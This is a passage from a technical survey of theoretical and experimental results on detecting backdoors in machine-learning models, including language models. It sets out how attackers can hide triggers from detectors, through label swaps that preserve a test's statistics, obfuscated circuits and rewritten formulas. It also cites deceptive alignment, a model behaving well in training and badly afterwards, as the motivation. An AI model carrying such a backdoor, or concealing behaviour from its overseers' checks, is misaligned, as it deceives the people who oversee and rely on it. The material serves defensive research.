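The bound shrinks quickly when clean data have more structure. If clean images were spread evenly over only $10^{12}$ plausible images, and the attacker used a random thousandth of those, the bound would be about 40,000 samples, fewer than CIFAR-10 has. The value of $\beta$ matters much less, since even $\beta = 10^{-1000}$ gives a bound of about $10^{3199}$ for the full set of images. If $\beta$ is exactly zero, however, clean and triggered inputs never coincide, and a detector that knows $P_0$ can flag any query with zero probability under $P_0$.

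Pichler and colleagues also prove that detection works when there are few possible inputs. By their formula, with 100 possible inputs and 10% of the training data poisoned, 3.8 million samples are enough for an error of 10%.

Under the theorem, every detector has some attack that defeats it. This is easier to believe than the claim that one attack defeats all detectors. A small example from the same paper shows how such an attack can arise with less exotic data. The detector tests whether the training data have the right distribution along one fixed direction. An attacker who knows the direction swaps the labels of some points and moves them so that this distribution stays exactly the same. With 150 samples, half of them poisoned, the test gave a p-value of 0.24 and raised no alarm. A test along a different direction could have detected the change.

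### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, let the attacker know the detector but not choose the trigger. They define defence as a game about a class $\mathcal F$ of functions that answer 0 or 1:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's strategy, chooses a distribution $D$ of inputs and an original function $f$ from the class.
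2. A random draw from $D$ determines the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on $x^*$, but may differ from $f$ on at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of inputs drawn from $D$.
4. A coin flip decides whether the defender receives $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger $x^*$. The defender sees the function's full description, can run it on further random inputs and has to say which case it is.

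The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some strategy wins with at least that probability against every attacker.

The trigger in this game is one complete input, not a pattern that the attacker can add to many inputs. It comes from the same distribution as clean inputs, so the defender cannot identify it from the input alone and has to find the evidence in the function.

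The attacker must choose $f$ before $x^*$ is drawn at random, because otherwise some backdoors would be impossible to detect. Take the class of functions that answer 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. An attacker who already knew $x^*$ could let $f$ answer 1 only on $x^*$, and let $f^*$ answer 1 only on some other random input. Whether given $f$ or $f^*$, the defender would receive a function that answers 1 on one random input, together with an unrelated random input. No strategy could distinguish the two cases, because the attacker has removed an existing special case instead of adding one.

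A random trigger meaningfully restricts the attacker. In the stop-sign attack, the attackers chose the sticker. The game is a better model of an attacker who has to change the answer for a customer they didn't choose, such as whoever pays for a favourable loan decision.

### Relearning the function and taking a vote

How well a defender with unlimited computing power can do depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class. This is the size of the largest set of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. Rules of the form "answer 1 if $x$ is greater than $a$" have VC dimension 1, because they can give either answer to a single number but can't answer 1 for a smaller number and 0 for a larger one. Rules that divide a plane with a straight line have VC dimension 3.

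Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\ 1-\Theta\big(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)\,\varepsilon\big)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ means that the expression is exact up to a constant factor. The defender wins almost every time if the attacker may change far fewer than one in $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal F)$ inputs.

The detector that achieves this tries to recover the original answer:

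1. It draws about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs and labels them with the function it received.
2. It uses a learning algorithm to predict the answer to the query from these examples alone.
3. It repeats both steps many times with new random inputs.
4. It rejects the query if more than half of the predictions differ from the answer the function actually gives.

$f$ and $f^*$ differ on so few inputs that each sample has at least an 80% chance of containing none of those inputs. When a sample contains none, all its answers match those of $f$, and the learner's prediction for $x^*$ is probably the original answer. Each sample still has up to a 20% chance of containing a changed answer, so the detector takes a vote across the predictions from different samples.

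For a class with a VC dimension of 10 and an attacker who may change one answer in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs. According to the proof, the detector then makes the wrong decision at most about 0.015% of the time, given enough votes.

No detector can do much better. If the class of possible models has VC dimension $d$, the attacker can choose $d$ inputs for which every combination of answers is possible, make them the only inputs that occur, and pick their answers at random. Changing one answer produces another combination that was equally likely, so a detector can't tell that the answer was changed.

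For deep networks, the condition on $\varepsilon$ is very strict. Suppose the VC dimension of ResNet-18 were only as large as its number of weights, about 11 million. The proof would then guarantee better results than a coin flip only if the attacker changed fewer than about 3 answers in a billion. In the original traffic-sign experiment, the backdoored network's average accuracy was 0.7 percentage points lower than the clean network's, so the two must have disagreed on far more than 3 answers in a billion.

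### When the defender's time is limited

The learning algorithm in the general proof takes exponential time, so it is useless in practice. But some classes are efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable, which means that a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, find a rule with a small error from random labelled examples. Christiano and colleagues show that a defender can use such an algorithm in the same voting procedure, so every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. Their proof uses 922 votes for 99% confidence. The defender could train the 922 rules in advance, but would have to run all of them on every query.

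Some classes of functions can be defended even though they can't be learned efficiently. For example, a class can consist of random functions, any two of which disagree on about half of all inputs. Nobody can learn such a function efficiently, but an attacker can't backdoor it either, because no other function in the class agrees with it almost everywhere. Even if each function is also allowed one hard-coded exception, the defender only has to check whether the query is that exception.

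For functions in general, efficient defence is impossible under standard cryptographic assumptions. Christiano and colleagues prove this for Boolean circuits of polynomial size, which are networks of logic gates that can carry out any efficient computation. The attacker starts with a pseudorandom function, whose answers look like coin flips to anyone who doesn't have its secret key. A "punctured" version of the key gives the right answer on every input except one, where the answer still looks like a coin flip. The proof compares three circuits, each obfuscated so that its inner workings are hidden:

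- The original circuit $f$ contains the full key.
- An intermediate circuit contains a key punctured at $x^*$ and stores the correct answer for $x^*$ separately. It behaves exactly like $f$, so the obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable to efficient detectors.
- The backdoored circuit $f^*$ is the same as the intermediate one, except that the stored answer is wrong. To notice this, a detector would have to know the correct answer, which looks like a coin flip even to someone who has extracted the punctured key.

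An efficient detector therefore can't do noticeably better than chance, even though the circuit contains the evidence. With unlimited time, defence would be easy, because $f^*$ differs from $f$ on only one of the $2^n$ possible $n$-bit inputs, and the VC dimension grows much more slowly than $2^n$.

Neural networks can imitate circuits, so a malicious supplier could in principle build such a model on purpose. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce one. The theorem leaves open whether defence is possible for more limited kinds of network.

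### Checking how the answer came about

Decision trees allow a much faster defence. A decision tree tests one input bit at a time, branching on each result, until it reaches a leaf that contains the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count the tests the tree makes on a query and reject the query if there are too many.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves, the attacker may change the answer for at most one in $2^{40}$ inputs (about one in a trillion), and the defender rejects any query that takes 20 questions or more. Each leaf at depth 20 or more receives at most one in $2^{20}$ random inputs, so the defender falsely rejects at most $1{,}000/2^{20}$, or about 0.1%, of random inputs to the original tree.

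The original tree also almost certainly needs fewer than 20 questions to reach its answer for the random trigger $x^*$. If the backdoored tree also needed fewer than 20, every input with the same answers as $x^*$ to both sets of questions would get the changed result. The two sets contain at most 38 questions, so these inputs would make up at least one in $2^{38}$ of all inputs, which is more than the attacker may change. The backdoored tree therefore needs at least 20 questions for $x^*$, and the defender rejects $x^*$.

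This check does not require relearning the function or using other inputs. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it uses the way the function computes its answer. The detectors that follow a query through a network's layers take a broadly similar approach, but there is no comparable proof for them.

Checking the mechanism is harder in circuits. Christiano and colleagues give an example, found by Thomas Read, in which the original formula outputs 1 if the last two bits are both 1. The backdoored formula also outputs 1 on one other input, where the last bit is 0 and all the others are 1. The obvious way to write the backdoored formula includes a part that becomes active on almost no other input, which a defender could notice. But the attacker can rewrite the formula so that, on random inputs, every gate receives each combination of values at least an eighth of the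 time, and a defender who looks for unusual activity at individual gates would then find nothing.

Christiano and colleagues ask whether shallow circuits, whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input size, are efficiently defendable. These circuits are not efficiently learnable if a certain number-theoretic problem is hard, so a positive answer would give a natural example of a class that is easier to defend than to learn. Nobody seems to have published an answer.

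Their interest in these questions comes from deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training and badly once it detects that training is over. Relearning is a doubtful remedy for this, since the same kind of training produced the problem. Checking the mechanism might still work, because the part of the model that detects the end of training would be active on the inputs that trigger bad behaviour and inactive on most others.

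### Relearning the trigger rule from examples

Most published attacks poison the training data and rely on ordinary training to produce the backdoor, rather than choosing a function directly. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that attacking this way limits how well an attacker can hide the trigger.

Let $V(x) = 1$ if input $x$ contains a trigger, and $0$ otherwise. The attacker trains the model on $m$ inputs whose labels depend on $V$. If the backdoor works, it activates on new triggered inputs but not on clean ones, so the training procedure has learned $V$ from $m$ labelled examples. A defender who has $m$ examples from the same distribution, each marked as triggered or clean, can use the same procedure to train a detector. The detector misses triggers about as often as the attack fails, and its false positive rate matches how often the backdoor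 activates on clean inputs.

If no efficient algorithm can learn $V$ from examples, training on poisoned labels can't install it. An attacker who wants cryptographic protection therefore has to install $V$ another way, such as by editing the weights or tampering with the random numbers used in training. The undetectable backdoors of 2022 use these methods.

Kaneko tested the argument on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. In one experiment, the inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, an input was triggered if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, it was triggered if the sum of all 16 numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. Another experiment used three published attacks on text. In each case, the attacker trained a model to answer triggered inputs with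 a fixed sentence, and the defender trained a copy of the same base model to say whether an input was triggered.

The table gives results with 10,000 triggered training examples. Accuracy is the average of the percentages of triggered and clean inputs handled correctly, so guessing gives 50%. The first two rows show the range across the four models, and the other rows show averages.

| Trigger rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
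|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| All 16 positions with secret weights | 50–51% | 48–51% |
| Grammatical template | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Word statistics | 90% | 88% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models reached 82% to 87% accuracy on their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones, because they had memorised the examples without learning the rule.

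Another test made the trigger a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the text. Kaneko measured how many examples the attacker and the defender each needed to reach 5% error, using sample sizes that roughly tripled at each step. In every case, the defender needed either the same number as the attacker or one step more. The theorem's guarantee that the defender needs no more examples than the attacker holds only if the defender copies the attacker's procedure exactly, but Kaneko's defender learned to answer yes or no instead.

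The main obstacle is getting the examples. The theorem assumes that the defender already has inputs it knows are triggered, which a new victim lacks. A service that received ten triggered queries a day would need almost three years to collect 10,000, and someone would have to recognise each one. Kaneko suggests finding examples through red teaming and investigating past incidents.

Kaneko also tried to generate examples from the backdoored model itself, using an existing method that searches for likely triggers. For triggers of one or two strings, this worked as well as using correctly labelled examples. For three to eight strings, it needed about three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed. Kaneko gave the search the sentence the attacker wanted the model to produce, but a defender who knows that sentence could block it in the model's output. Relearning the trigger is more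 useful when the malicious answer looks like a normal one, such as "speed limit", but the search would then be harder.

The relearned detectors are also too inaccurate for most services. If 88% accuracy means that a detector wrongly flags 12% of clean inputs, a service with 100,000 queries a day would have about 12,000 false alarms daily.

The theorem covers only attacks that poison labels, which excludes clean-label attacks. It also requires the training inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs used in the attack. An attacker who trains with a faint overlay and later uses a stronger one breaks this condition.

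### How the results fit together

Two of the results rely on relearning. The voting detector of Christiano and colleagues relearns the original function from samples in which a random trigger hardly ever appears, so it needs no triggered examples. Kaneko's defender does need them, because it relearns the trigger rule. In the table, "efficient" again means polynomial time.

| Result | Who picks the trigger | How the attacker alters the model | What the defender has | Verdict |
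|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signatures | The attacker | Adds a signature check | Efficient computing, queries to the model | Can't distinguish the model from an honest one |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, random features | The attacker | Tampers with the random weights | Efficient computing, all weights and training data | Can't distinguish the model from an honest one |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | The attacker | Tampers with the random first layer | Unlimited computing, all weights | Can hardly distinguish the model from an honest one |
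| Pichler and colleagues | The attacker | Poisons the training data | Unlimited computing, the training data and the exact clean distribution | No detector works against every attack, unless there are very few possible inputs |
| Christiano and colleagues, any class | A random draw | Chooses another function from the class | Unlimited computing, the function and random inputs | Detection works if the change is rare compared with 1/VC |
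| Christiano and colleagues, learnable classes | A random draw | Chooses another function from the class | Efficient computing, the function and random inputs | Detection works if the change is rare enough |
| Christiano and colleagues, circuits | A random draw | Chooses an obfuscated circuit | Efficient computing, the circuit and random inputs | Detection is no better than chance |
| Christiano and colleagues, decision trees | A random draw, with all inputs equally likely | Chooses another tree of limited size | One run of the tree | Detection works if the change is rare enough |
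| Kaneko | The attacker | Poisons labels only | Efficient computing, as many labelled examples as the attacker used | The defender can relearn the trigger rule |
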